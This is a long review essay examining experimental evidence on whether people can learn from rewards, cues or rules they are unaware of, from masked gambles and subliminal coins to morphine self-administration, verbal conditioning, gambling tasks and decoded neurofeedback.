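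How much regression to the mean matters depends on the study. In Mastropasqua and Turatto's first experiment, the participants kept in the analysis had an average d-prime of 0.08 for seeing the arrow. Including the four excluded participants raises the average to only about 0.17, still well below the 0.45 for learning. Their awareness test was also better than the others because it simply asked which way the arrow pointed. So regression to the mean probably can't explain their whole result. But participants took the test after 360 gambles and could no longer win money, so some may not have tried very hard.

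Pessiglione and colleagues checked whether people who did better on the awareness test also won more. The correlation was 0.26, which was not significant. But with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so this check could easily have missed a real connection.

The samples were small as well, from 22 people in the first study to 55 in the one by Atas and colleagues. In a small study, only a fairly large effect reaches significance, so published effects tend to be overestimates. Only repeating the experiments can show whether that happened here.

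### Studies that found no learning

Reber and colleagues did this with 29 people and pictures of everyday objects. A picture appeared for 67 milliseconds between masks, and the researchers added random specks to make it harder to see, adjusting the amount for each person and each picture. In each of four runs, one picture won money and another lost it. The first run had no specks, and the later ones had more and more. This is what happened in the last three:

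| Run | d-prime for identifying the picture | Gambled on winning picture | Gambled on losing picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2.51 | 87% | 27% |
| Third | 1.19 | 67% | 36% |
| Fourth | 0.56 | 50% | 41% |

The difference in the last run was not significant, even though people could still identify the pictures better than chance.

Nobody in this experiment saw nothing at all, so Reber and colleagues estimated what such a person would have learned. For each participant they fitted a straight line:

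d-prime for learning = slope × d-prime for identification + intercept

The intercept is the expected learning of someone whose identification score is zero. If people learn from cues they can't see, the intercept should be positive. It averaged −0.09, which was not reliably different from zero. The slope was 0.92, so learning increased almost one for one with the ability to identify the cue.

This design avoids both main faults of the early studies. The awareness test had as many trials as the gamble, and the researchers didn't have to exclude anyone for seeing too much. But the crucial number is an extrapolation from four points per person. The runs also always went from clear to unclear, and Reber and colleagues accept that people may have kept looking for the pictures when they should have relied on a gut feeling.

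Most of the other negative evidence comes from Lina Skora, Ryan Scott and their co-workers. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) tried two forms of the task, one modelled on the original and designed to be more sensitive. The main changes, according to Jurchiș (2023), were that they set the exposure time separately for each person and checked awareness on every trial. They found evidence that no unconscious learning took place.

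Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, then repeated Pessiglione and colleagues' experiment in its original design. This was a registered replication, so they committed to their plan before they knew the results. They planned to run an improved version if the effect appeared. An online atlas of replications lists the replication as a failure and quotes their finding of "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

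A person might learn which cues are bad without managing to act on it, and his body might then react even if his choices were random. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) looked for such a reaction in heart rate, which normally slows more after a mistake than after a success. They used masked symbols and visible gold tokens. After every trial, they asked participants whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. A correct answer with some confidence counted as awareness.

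When people were aware of the symbol, the gap between heartbeats after the outcome was about 23 milliseconds longer for a loss than for a win, compared with a difference of about 1 millisecond when they were unaware. They could see the losses equally well either way, so the heart seems to have responded to their being wrong about a symbol, and not just to losing a token. Their choices on unaware trials also showed no learning, with a d-prime of 0.07. But there was no clear learning on the aware trials either, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare people who learned with people who didn't. The researchers argue that the heart's response comes before any improvement in choices.

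Skora, Scott and Jocham added a direct comparison with visible cues. Their participants had 70 trials with a visible pair of symbols and 70 with a masked pair, and they saw the tokens they won and lost in both cases. Among the 25 people analysed, the d-prime for learning was 2.90 with the visible symbols and 0.03 with the masked ones.

After each learning phase, the participants gambled on the same symbols for another 70 trials, now always masked. For one pair, they had just learned in plain view which symbol won and which lost, so they only had to recognize the symbols. They still chose at random, with a d-prime of −0.26 that was not reliably different from zero.

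### Whether these studies could have missed a real effect

Skora, Scott and Jocham dropped every masked trial on which the participant judged the symmetry correctly and with some confidence, which was 17% of the trials. They also dropped 12 people who had too many such trials. They wanted to keep only trials without awareness, but an unconscious effect might itself produce a correct answer and a slight hunch. In that case, they would have removed the trials on which the effect was strongest.

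The rule also removes confident answers that are right but keeps those that are wrong. Suppose a participant thinks he saw the symbol on 20 of 100 trials and is right on 15 of them. The researchers drop those 15 and keep the other 5, on which he probably mistook a winning symbol for a losing one or the reverse. If he guesses on the other 80 trials, he will be right on about 40 of the 85 that remain, or 47%. This would push the measured learning slightly below zero and could hide a small real effect.

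This problem is worse because, in both the 2022 and the 2024 study, people rated their confidence after seeing the outcome, and winning may have made them more confident. In the heart-rate study, people won almost twice as many gambles as they lost on trials that counted as aware. This may be because people who saw the symbol used it, but whatever the reason, excluding those trials removes more wins than losses.

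The size of this bias is hard to estimate, but it can't explain the result of Reber and colleagues, because they didn't remove any trials for awareness.

The second worry is about the statistics. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and here a value under about one third counts as evidence that there was no learning. Skora, Scott and Jocham report a Bayes factor of 0.06 for the masked symbols, well below that threshold, but the value depends on how large they assumed the learning would be if it existed. They had planned to use a d-prime of 0.7, estimated from Pessiglione and colleagues. After the original effect failed to replicate, they used 1.79, which came from people learning about cues they could see.

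A result near zero looks like stronger evidence against learning when the expected effect is larger, because it is further from the prediction. Here the change makes little difference. With an expected effect of 0.7, the same data give a Bayes factor of roughly 0.15, which is still under one third. Skora, Scott and Jocham report that their conclusion holds for any expected effect of 0.32 or more. But with an expected effect of 0.1, the Bayes factor is about 0.8, which supports neither learning nor its absence. The heart-rate study is less conclusive. Its Bayes factor is 0.27, and the data support the absence of learning only if the expected effect is 0.6 or more.

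It therefore matters how large the effect is supposed to be. The table below puts the studies on the same scale, with a rough 95% range calculated from the published averages and standard errors. The first value is converted from average winnings and the third from the percentage of correct choices.

| Study | People analysed | Learning from unseen cues (d-prime) | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
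| Pessiglione and colleagues | 20 | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| Mastropasqua and Turatto, first experiment | 21 | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| Pine and colleagues | 40 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Reber and colleagues, intercept | 29 | −0.09 | −0.47 to 0.29 |
| Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) | 27 | 0.07 | −0.09 to 0.23 |
| Skora, Scott and Jocham | 25 | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.17 |

The heart-rate study found about as much unconscious learning as Pine and colleagues did, though it reports a failure to find any and they report a successful demonstration. Pine and colleagues' estimate had a narrower margin of error, so it could be distinguished from zero.

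The later results are compatible with a small effect, around 51 or 52 correct choices in a hundred, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the first two studies reported. A few undetected glimpses of the cue would also produce an effect this small, and none of the awareness tests in these studies was precise enough to rule them out. A convincing demonstration would need far more trials and an awareness test at least as sensitive as the gamble.

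A third worry is that the faint symbols and strong masks may have let so little through that the brain could not tell one symbol from the other. If so, the experiment could not show whether people can learn from unconscious information, because there was hardly any to learn from. Skora, Scott and Jocham conclude that people need to be aware of a cue both to learn about it and to act on what they have learned, but a lack of information would explain more simply why participants chose at random even after learning in plain view. Skora, Scott and Jocham reply that similar masks have let other participants learn simple associations between sights and sounds, so some information probably does get through.

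Their conclusion also seems too broad. They cite experiments in which a masked "stop" signal slowed or cancelled a button press, so an unseen cue can affect a response that people have already learned. They suggest two possible reasons for the different results. Those experiments mixed masked signals with visible ones, which may have kept the instruction active. Stopping an action that is already under way may also be easier than choosing between two.

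The participants in the 2024 study did respond to the money. After a win on a masked trial, they tended to repeat what they had just done, 56% of the time during learning and 60% in the gambles that followed. This was a poor strategy, since the next symbol was as likely to be a loser as a winner. But the outcome of the last gamble was the only thing they could consciously see that looked useful.

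## Experiments that hide the reward itself

The masked gambles hid the symbol but left the coin visible. Hiding the reward is harder, because it must be strong enough to change what a person does but too weak to be noticed. Few researchers have tried it, and they have hidden rather different things.

### A coin behind a mask

*How the Level of Reward Awareness Changes the Computational and Electrophysiological Signatures* (Correa, Noorman and colleagues, 2018) is the closest counterpart to the masked gamble. Thirty-two people chose repeatedly between two buttons, and after each choice a picture of a coin showed whether they had earned 50 cents or 1 cent. The better button led to the larger coin 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. The buttons occasionally swapped roles, so people could only do well by keeping track of the recent coins. Masks made the coin harder to see, but participants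 still knew which button they had pressed and that they were playing for money.

When the coin was harder to see, people learned less from the outcomes, but they still learned something. They also repeated their earlier choices more often, regardless of what those choices had earned. Correa and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to distinguish brain activity associated with reward learning from activity associated with repetition, and found that these signals changed with the coin's visibility. They conclude that awareness of the reward helps people adjust their choices from one trial to the next.

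The extra repetition looks like an effect of the habit system that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose, which strengthens whatever the learner does, regardless of reward. If masking deprives the value system of information, the habit system should have more influence. But a simpler explanation is that people consciously decide to stay with the same button because they can't tell what reward their last choice brought, and so have no reason to change it.

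Was the learning that remained unconscious? Mason and Lavery doubt it, because they think the masking failed and left participants with some awareness of the coins. Even a little would be enough. Suppose that a participant identifies the coin correctly with probability p and otherwise mistakes it for the other one. To her, the better button seems to pay 50 cents with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), and the worse one with probability 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p). The difference between them is

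apparent advantage of the better button = 0.4 × (2p − 1)

Someone who always sees the coin gets the full advantage of 40 percentage points. Someone who is right about the coin 75% of the time gets 20 points, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 8, and someone who is guessing gets none. So we would expect weaker learning from people who consciously glimpsed some of the coins and learned from those in the ordinary way.

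Whether such glimpses count as awareness depends on the criterion. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, the experiment with masked animal names, is evidence that people can do better than chance at judging things they didn't see. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* argues the opposite, because people's confidence in their judgements of masked images matched that of an ideal observer. This suggests that anyone who does better than chance has probably had some conscious experience of the image. On that view, a participant who could tell 50 cents from 1 cent at all was aware of the reward.

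The formula also weakens Correa and colleagues' own conclusion. It predicts that learning will fall as the coin gets harder to identify, yet it has no term for awareness. A mask removes information along with awareness, so the drop in learning doesn't show that awareness itself was helping.

It is also difficult to establish that a masked coin was invisible. In *How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention*, the researchers flashed coins worth 5 Swiss francs or 5 cents for 16 milliseconds. While the coins served as rewards, every participant reported seeing only the mask. In a later check, participants detected 59% of the masked coins on average, and the researchers report that this did not differ from chance.

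The trials with no coin are the more useful comparison. People answered 83% of those correctly, so they reported a coin on about 17% of them. A hit rate of 59% with a false-alarm rate of 17% gives a d-prime of about 1.2, which means they were fairly good at telling a masked coin from no coin. That makes it hard to call these coins undetectable, even though the figure is rough because it uses averages over people who differed a lot. People could still notice a coin without seeing which one it was.

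### Working for morphine that people could not feel

A picture of a coin only stands for a reward, so the person has to recognize it and know that somebody will pay out. A drug acts on the brain directly, and an experimenter can hide it just by making the dose small enough.

In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) studied five volunteers who had injected heroin in the past. Every 100 presses of a lever briefly turned on a light. After 30 rounds, the light stayed on for 15 minutes and the volunteer got an injection into a muscle. Each injection therefore required 3,000 presses, which would take 25 minutes at two presses a second. Volunteers could earn one injection each weekday, and the dose stayed the same all week.

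The researchers also asked the volunteers how much they liked the drug, whether they could detect it and what they thought it was, and gave them a questionnaire scale that measures drug-induced euphoria. This is what they found:

| Injection | Who kept pressing | What the volunteers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Pressing was not sustained | (the baseline for the other doses) |
| 3.75 mg of morphine | Four of five | No different from placebo |
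| 7.5 mg and 15 mg | All five | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | All five | Liked it and identified it as "dope" |

At the first dose, four of the five volunteers must have responded to something the morphine did, though their answers to the questions gave no sign of it. The volunteers saw the light and felt the needle, but both also came with the placebo, which did not keep people pressing. Lamb and colleagues take this as evidence against theories that people take opioids for the euphoria. The middle doses also support that conclusion, since everyone worked for 7.5 mg without consistently reporting that it did anything.

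Crude measurement could still explain much of this. A person who has taken heroin for years knows what a strong dose feels like. If the small dose only left him a little warmer or less restless, he might say he had felt no drug, just as a cautious observer denies seeing a faint image. The questions covered whether he could detect the drug as well as whether it was pleasant, but he still had to decide what counted as detecting it.

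Five people is also a very small sample for showing that ratings did *not* change. In a simple paired comparison of five people, the average difference from placebo has to be about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect that most of the volunteers felt. A more convincing test would have given each person the small dose and the placebo many times in random order and required them to guess which was which.

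The volunteers' past heroin use also complicates the result. It may have taught them to notice faint signs of an opioid in the body, or changed how strongly their brains responded to one, so we can't infer from these five that a person who had never taken an opioid would work for a dose he couldn't feel. Expecting a drug can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would have kept them pressing for the placebo too.

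Experience also explains why they pressed the lever at all, since they didn't discover it by accident and get hooked on 3.75 mg. Mason and Lavery class the study as one of performance, in which the reward affects how much people do something they already know how to do. This seems right about the pressing itself, but a little too strict about how it changed. People gave up on the placebo and carried on for the morphine, so the injections they had received must have affected what they did on later days. That is a kind of learning from reward, even if they learned only whether an old action was still worth the effort.

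Such small doses probably motivate people only weakly. *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, by Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, describes a related experiment in which people could work for morphine or money. The researchers first found the lowest and highest doses that each person would work for. When they then raised the money on offer to $2, people worked less for the lowest dose but not for the highest. Lamb and colleagues do not describe any such alternative, so even a very slight benefit may have kept their volunteers pressing the lever.

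### Heat that taught people without their noticing

In the third kind of experiment, the reward is a change in how hot something feels. A group in Mannheim developed the method to study chronic pain and first succeeded with it in *Implicit operant learning of pain sensitization* (Hölzl, Kleinböhl and Huse, 2005).

The idea depends on sensitization in the pain system, in which something hot held against the skin at a constant temperature can come to feel hotter. Suppose a person can control the temperature of a plate under her hand and is told only to keep it steady. As the plate seems to heat up, she turns it down a little. How far she turns it down measures her sensitivity to the heat, and she never has to say how much it hurts.

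The experimenter can then reward one kind of adjustment. For example, whenever the participant turns the plate down, its temperature might drop a bit further, which is a relief. If this works as a reward, she will turn it down more and more readily, as though she has become more sensitive to heat. *Implicit Operant Learning of Pain Sensitization and Habituation in Healthy Participants* (Becker, 2009), a doctoral thesis from the same group, explains why the reward should come from the heat itself. Earlier experimenters had used praise or money to change how much pain people reported, but praise might only change what people are willing to say.

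Mason and Lavery describe an experiment of this kind in which the researchers trained people to tolerate more and more heat. The participants thought that they were only keeping the temperature stable and didn't realize that there was anything to learn. They learned anyway, whether or not they could report the reinforcing stimulus. (Mason and Lavery say that this stimulus was a potentially painful *increase* in heat. Becker describes the reinforcement in this method as a *reduction* in painful input, which fits better with the usual idea of a reward.)

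*Awareness is awareness is awareness?* (Becker, Kleinböhl and Hölzl, 2012) makes the most careful claims about awareness. It distinguishes awareness of the reward rule, of the fact that this was a learning task, and of the reinforcing stimuli, and reports that people could learn without being aware of any of them. The study tested knowledge of the rule through behaviour as well as by asking, so its evidence doesn't rest only on what people could put into words. It also found that people learned less well when they were thinking about their own behaviour, even when those thoughts had little to do with the task.

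These results are useful, but they don't show that people learned from reward they didn't feel. The participants had to feel the temperature to hold it steady by feel. They apparently didn't notice that their own actions caused some of the changes. Similarly, a driver can feel every bump in the road without noticing that the bumps come when she drifts to the left, and her steering might still improve. The participants may have learned from heat sensations that they felt consciously but never singled out.

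The finding that learning doesn't depend on whether people can report the reinforcing stimulus also has a weakness. If those who could report it and those who couldn't learned about equally well, awareness may have made no difference, or there may have been too few people to detect one. The finding that thinking about one's behaviour interferes with learning is harder to dismiss, because thinking would be expected to help people who were secretly working out the rule, but distraction could also explain the interference.

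### Working harder is not the same as learning

A larger group of experiments on "subliminal reward" often comes up in this debate. In one that Mason and Lavery describe, people squeezed a handgrip for money, knowing that a harder squeeze would win them more and that the sum at stake varied. A picture of the money flashed up too briefly to see, and they squeezed harder when the sum was large. Other researchers have reported similar results with unseen pictures of food. Zedelius and colleagues found that people memorized words better after an unseen picture of a large reward, and two further studies found improvements on a demanding mental task and in switching between tasks.

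These experiments hide a cue, a picture shown before the person acts that signals how much she can win, rather than the reward itself. *Effort responses to suboptimal reward cues are related to striatal dopaminergic functioning* uses a typical procedure. It shows the participant a coin worth 1 or 50 cents for either 17 or 300 milliseconds, between masks. She then decides whether a grid of squares and triangles contains an odd or even number of triangles, and keeps more of the coin's value if she answers quickly. Afterwards, a screen shows whether she was right.

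The participant knows from the start what to do and why a coin is worth having. If she tries harder after an unseen picture of a 50-cent coin, the picture has affected her effort, but she hasn't learned anything from it. Learning requires acting differently on later occasions because of what happened on earlier ones, whereas this effect could in principle appear in full on the first trial.

The incentive experiments are therefore less relevant here than their name suggests, though they do test whether unseen stimuli can influence motivation. The evidence that they can is broad, covering squeezing, memory and attention, but most of these studies used a new task instead of repeating an old one exactly. This makes the support weaker than it looks, because researchers who try a new task and find nothing may not publish. The masked gamble result also seemed well established until Skora and colleagues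 failed to replicate it.

The evidence for unconscious "liking" has a similar problem. Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge use the word, in quotation marks, for a positive reaction that need not involve felt pleasure. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which thirsty people drank more after unseen happy faces than after unseen angry ones. Mason and Lavery count this as a sign that emotional stimuli can change how much someone drinks without requiring sentience.

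But the participants also rated the drink more highly. They tasted it and could report liking it. They just didn't know that a face had influenced them. Similarly, a man can enjoy his lunch more because the sun is out without ever thinking about the weather. So the experiment shows that a feeling can have an unnoticed cause, which is much less surprising than an unfelt pleasure. It doesn't involve learning either, because the faces didn't depend on how much people drank.

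Watanabe and Haruno (2015), in *Effects of subconscious and conscious emotions on human cue–reward association learning*, showed people an emotional face just before a cue that predicted reward. People learned faster when the face appeared for 27 or 33 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously, and also when it was visible at 47 milliseconds. The effect was smallest at 40 milliseconds, on the border between the two. This dip is odd, and someone would need to replicate it before building a theory on it. The hidden face changed how quickly people learned which cue led to a reward, but it was neither the cue nor the reward.

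### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the simplest case, in which a person learns a completely new action from a reward she never notices. Participants in the masked-money experiments had instructions and often received explicit feedback about their earnings. In 2022 Mason and Lavery considered it unknown whether a subliminal reward could teach anyone such a task from scratch.

An experiment could hide the reward by making it too weak to feel. A person would sit in front of a panel of levers and knobs without being told that any of them does anything. One lever would sometimes deliver the reward. If she came to use that lever more than the others, the reward might have taught her. To rule out a general effect on her mood or restlessness, the experimenters would give a second person the same rewards at the same moments, whatever he did with his own levers. Only the first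 person's rewards would depend on her actions, so only she should develop a preference for the lever that delivers them.

The hard part is finding a suitable reward. A masked picture of a coin is a poor choice because it is worth nothing to someone who doesn't know she is earning money, and telling her would spoil the experiment. A small dose of a drug avoids this problem, but it has to act quickly. As with Thorndike's cats, a long delay would probably prevent learning, and an injection into a muscle takes time to work. In the morphine experiment, the light and the needle marked when the volunteer had earned his dose. Here the drug would have to arrive without any such signal, perhaps through a drip that was already running, and start to act within seconds.

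To test awareness, the experimenter could give the participant the drug or a placebo many times through the same drip, each time asking her to guess which she had received and say how confident she was. The test would be best done after the learning phase, even though she might be tired by then, because testing her earlier would alert her to the drug.

A clear success would bear on animal sentience as well as human psychology. Mason and Lavery suggest that learning an arbitrary new action may be a sign of sentience in animals, partly because they know of no convincing case of such learning without awareness. A person who learned a new action from a reward she couldn't detect would be such a case. A failure would be harder to interpret. It might mean that people have to feel a reward to learn a new action from it, or only that the dose was too small to affect learning as well as too small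 to feel. To tell these apart, the experimenter could give the same dose to people who see a light whenever they earn it, and compare them with people who see the light but get a placebo. If the drug made no difference even then, the dose was probably too small to affect learning.

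## Experiments that hide the rule connecting action and reward

The office worker who always takes the faster lift has never connected his choice with the shorter wait. Experimenters can put people in his position by letting them see the reward without telling them what earns it. This method doesn't use masks or tiny doses, which weaken the information reaching the brain, so a failure to learn is easier to interpret than in the masked gambles. But people may work out part of the rule for themselves, and the experimenter has to find out how much.

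### A murmur for plural nouns

In the 1950s the psychologist Joel Greenspoon asked people to say any words they could think of for fifty minutes. With some of them, the experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Verbal Conditioning*, these people used more than twice as many plural nouns. Greenspoon interviewed everyone afterwards and dropped those who had noticed that the murmur followed plurals. An early follow-up, *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, describes the remaining participants as unable to report either the murmur or the change in what they were saying.

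Greenspoon's experiment, published in 1955, looked like clear evidence that a reward can shape what people say without their knowledge. But in the early 1960s Don Dulany questioned people more closely and found that many had a theory about the murmur. They thought the experimenter approved when they stayed with one kind of thing. The theory was wrong, but it worked because someone who had said "rubies" and heard "mmm-hmm" would go on to "emeralds" and "pearls", which are also plural.

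A simple calculation shows how well this can work. Suppose that a speaker says words in series of two, and that one series in four consists of plural nouns. A quarter of her words are then plurals. If she continues a series to six words whenever she hears approval, but still ends the others after two, every four series will contain six plurals and six other words. The share of plurals has doubled to half without her thinking about plurals, and if the interviewer asks about them, she will honestly say that she noticed nothing.

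Later researchers tried to measure awareness better. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* used a task in which people make up sentences and the experimenter approves of certain pronouns. It replaced the interview with a new objective test of what people knew, and only the aware participants improved. More trials did not change how often people used the approved pronouns. This is a problem for the idea that each approval automatically strengthens a habit, because more approvals should then have had a larger effect.

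The link between awareness and improvement doesn't show which came first. A speaker who has already begun to say "I" more often will hear "good" more often, which gives her more chances to notice the rule. "Good" may also be a reward only for someone who takes it to mean she got something right, and such a person is already looking for a rule.

Verplanck, in *Unaware of where's awareness*, made a related complaint from the behaviourist side. He thought these experiments mixed up the question of which responses belong together with whether a murmured "mmm-hmm" remains rewarding. Rewarding plural nouns this way might show that conditioning occurs, but he doubted that it was the best way to settle anything else.

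William Brewer of the University of Illinois drew the most sweeping conclusion in his 1974 review of the field, "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". Brewer accepted that people change their behaviour when someone rewards them, but he thought they do so because they form conscious beliefs about what brings the reward and then act on them. Some of his best evidence came from experiments in which researchers told people that no more shocks would follow a signal. The participants' fear responses often dropped at once, whereas a connection built up over many shocks should have taken many trials to fade.

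Brewer's review shows that the experiments up to 1974 could not rule out conscious beliefs as an explanation for the learning, but this doesn't mean such beliefs are always necessary. One experiment from that period is much harder to explain by conscious beliefs.

### A twitch too small to feel

Ralph Hefferline and colleagues (1959) rewarded an action that people didn't know they were making. Participants listened to music while electrodes recorded their muscle activity. Sometimes an unpleasant noise spoiled the music. A twitch of the left thumb, so small that only the electrodes could detect it, switched the noise off for 15 seconds, or postponed it if it was already off.

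Some participants believed that the experiment was about how noise affects body tension, and that they only had to listen. They twitched more and more often, and were astonished to hear afterwards that they had been controlling the noise. They were aware of the reward, because they heard the noise stop, but they didn't know that they were twitching or that twitching stopped the noise.

Hefferline and colleagues told other participants that some small movement would stop the noise, and left them to find it. These people also learned to twitch, but they didn't work out what they were doing. One thought he had discovered an elaborate sequence that involved rowing movements of the hands, wriggling his ankles, shifting his jaw and breathing out. A third group knew that the movement was a tiny twitch of the left thumb, but they mostly failed because they kept making deliberate twitches that were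 too big.

The third group's failure means that the evidence for unawareness doesn't depend only on an interview. Its members knew exactly what to do and wanted to do it, but they couldn't produce the twitch on purpose. People needed a meter that displayed the signal from the muscle, which the experimenters gave to a fourth group.

Conscious beliefs could still have played a part, as they did with the plurals. The man with the rowing movements presumably twitched his thumb as he made them. If he repeated the whole sequence because the noise had stopped, he was deliberately repeating an action he knew about, and in doing so he also repeated the twitch. But this explanation doesn't fit the people who thought they were only listening, unless they too were secretly trying things out.

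A better objection is that the quiet itself might have made people twitch, perhaps because thumbs move more when someone is enjoying the music. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed a second listener for each participant, who heard the same noise start and stop but had no control over it. This is one small experiment from 1959, but it remains among the best evidence that reward can shape an action without the person being aware of the action or the rule.

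### Four decks of cards

The most famous claim about hidden rules comes from a game that Antoine Bechara and colleagues developed at the University of Iowa. The player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. She turns over one card at a time from any deck, and doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card wins money, but some also carry a fine:

| Deck | Win on each card | Fines in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
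|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

At first A and B look better because they pay twice as much. A player has no reason to switch to C and D until she has received some of the fines.

Bechara and colleagues (1997) gave the game to ten healthy people and measured how much their skin sweated. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and again after every ten, to ask the players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. After about ten cards, the players began to sweat more just before they reached for A or B. They also started to choose these decks less often while still saying they had no idea what was going on. By about card 50, they reported a hunch that A and B were riskier. By card 80, seven of the ten could explain why. The other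 three never could, but they still chose well.

The researchers concluded that a bodily signal steers people towards good choices before they know which choices are good. They also tested six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. None of them sweated before choosing a bad deck, and they kept choosing badly, including the three who could eventually explain which decks were bad.

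Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) thought the questions were too vague. Suppose a player has just lost $1,250 on deck B after winning $500 from it. She knows that B has cost her $750, and that is enough to make her try another deck. But if someone asks her to explain the game, she may well say she doesn't understand it yet. So Maia and McClelland repeated the experiment with more specific questions. They asked players to rate each deck, estimate what it would win or lose on average, and say which one they would pick if they had to stay with a single deck.

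When players were choosing well, their answers to these questions nearly always showed that they knew enough about the decks to justify their choices. Their answers even showed knowledge of the best strategy more reliably than their play did, which is the reverse of what Bechara and colleagues had claimed.

Answering the questions may have given players some of this knowledge. A player who has just rated four decks will probably pay more attention to them afterwards, and so know more the next time. But that doesn't strengthen the original result, because vague questions still can't show that players lacked the knowledge. The sweating is also ambiguous. Decks A and B have larger wins and fines as well as worse results, so people may sweat before choosing them just because more money is at stake.

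The card game therefore provides little support for learning without awareness of the rule. Its rule is too easy to find. A person needs only a rough memory of what each deck has cost her, and most people can report that if someone asks the right question. (Researchers have also used gambling tasks with people who have amnesia, for whom such memories are less available.)

### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

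In decoded neurofeedback, researchers reward people for producing a particular pattern of brain activity. They put a person in a brain scanner, show him several kinds of picture, and train a program called a decoder to recognize from his brain activity which kind he is looking at. Then they take the pictures away and choose the brain activity pattern for one kind of picture as the target. The decoder calculates how closely his current brain activity matches the target, and the closer the match, the larger a disc on the screen grows and the more money he earns. Nobody tells him what the disc measures, so he has to do something with his mind that makes it grow.

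Neurofeedback is attractive because, unlike a masked picture, it might produce a strong signal in the brain without the person becoming aware of what the signal represents (Cherkaoui, 2022, *Unconscious Associative Learning with Decoded Neuroreinforcement*).

Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues (2011) tried it with ten people and three striped patterns, tilted at 10, 70 and 130 degrees. Each participant's target was the activity that one tilt produced in the early visual areas. Over five or ten days of training, participants learned to produce activity that resembled the target, and afterwards they were better at recognizing the target tilt in a noisy image, but not the other two tilts. None of them guessed that the disc had anything to do with tilted stripes. When the experimenters explained this and asked them which tilt had been their target, their answers were no better than chance.

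That last test is sensible, but ten guesses can't show much. With three tilts to choose from, at least seven of the ten people would have to be right for the result to be significant. If five of them knew their tilt and the other five guessed, the result would be significant only about 54% of the time.

A participant could also have used a conscious strategy without knowing the target. People in these experiments try strategies such as remembering a holiday or doing sums, and Cherkaoui lists the ones his own participants reported. Suppose a man pictures a leaning ladder and the disc grows. He pictures it again, earns more money, and trains the part of his visual cortex that responds to that tilt. He would be like Dulany's speakers, who found a theory that was wrong but worked. He knows what he is picturing and that it earns him money, but he doesn't know why.

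Cherkaoui thinks that the lack of instructions makes awareness checks unnecessary, but this seems too strong. People who aren't told the target may well not know how the researchers would describe it, but they can still know about a mental action that happens to produce it. To test whether strategies matter, researchers could ask new people to use, without any disc or money, the strategies that successful participants reported. If the decoder detected the target pattern in the new people, strategies could explain the learning. If it didn't, that would be evidence against a conscious strategy, though people may not describe their thoughts well enough for someone else to copy them.

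Aurelio Cortese, Hakwan Lau and Mitsuo Kawato (2020) used a decoder differently. Their participants chose between two options, and the option more likely to win depended on whether the decoder classified their brain activity at that moment as more like the activity for leftward or rightward motion. The participants knew which option they had chosen and saw whether they had won, but the cue for the better option was their own brain activity. Within 200 trials, they still learned to choose the better option more often.

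A hidden strategy is less of a worry here because participants didn't have to produce any particular pattern. But they might have had a passing impression of movement and used it as an ordinary conscious cue. Cortese and colleagues also found that learning was linked to how well people's confidence matched the quality of their choices. Someone who is more confident when she is right has some awareness of being right, even if she can't say why. So this experiment may show that people can learn without awareness of the cue or the rule, while still being aware that one option seems better.

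Cherkaoui rewarded people for producing brain activity associated with a cue and then looked at their choices. He found an effect on how variable the choices were, which is weaker evidence of learning than a clear preference for the rewarded cue would be.

### A grammar that pays

It may be possible to know that an action will be rewarded without knowing why. An online experiment at Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania tested this with artificial grammars, complicated sets of rules about which letters can follow which. For example, the string VVTRVM follows grammar A, and VVTRXM follows grammar B.

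Participants believed they were doing a memory task. They looked at a string for five seconds and then had to pick it out from a pair. Nearly all of their answers were correct, but a correct answer earned a point and a pleasant picture only if the string came from one of two grammars. If it came from the other, they saw a neutral picture and a message that they had won nothing. After 128 trials, the researchers told participants that the rewarded strings had followed a set of rules, without saying what the rules were. Participants then saw 20 pairs of new strings and were asked to choose the string in each pair that was more likely to earn a reward. The researchers gave no feedback, so nobody could work out the rules by testing guesses at this stage.

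After each choice, participants said what it was based on. They could answer that they had guessed, that they had a feeling they couldn't explain, or that they were using a rule or a memory. The researchers told them to choose the last option even if their rule was incomplete or they weren't sure of it. These are the results for the 211 people analysed, with chance at 50%:

| Basis of the choice | Share of choices | Correct | Bayes factor for learning |
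|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 16% | 48.7% | 0.34 |
| Intuition or familiarity | 53% | 54.1% | 28.7 |
| Rule or memory | 31% | 52.7% | 1.3 |

The Bayes factor gives strong evidence that people chose better than chance when they had a feeling they couldn't explain. When they thought they were guessing, they probably were guessing, although the Bayes factor of 0.34 is just short of the usual threshold for saying that an effect is absent. People who thought they knew a rule did no better than those who didn't, which suggests that conscious rules weren't responsible for the success.

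So people apparently needed to be aware that one string seemed better, but didn't need to know the rule. The experimenters suggest that choosing well may still require conscious control, which would also fit the confidence result of Cortese and colleagues. But the contrast with guessing is less secure than it looks in the table. In a direct comparison that the researchers had not planned, intuition beat guessing by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.067).

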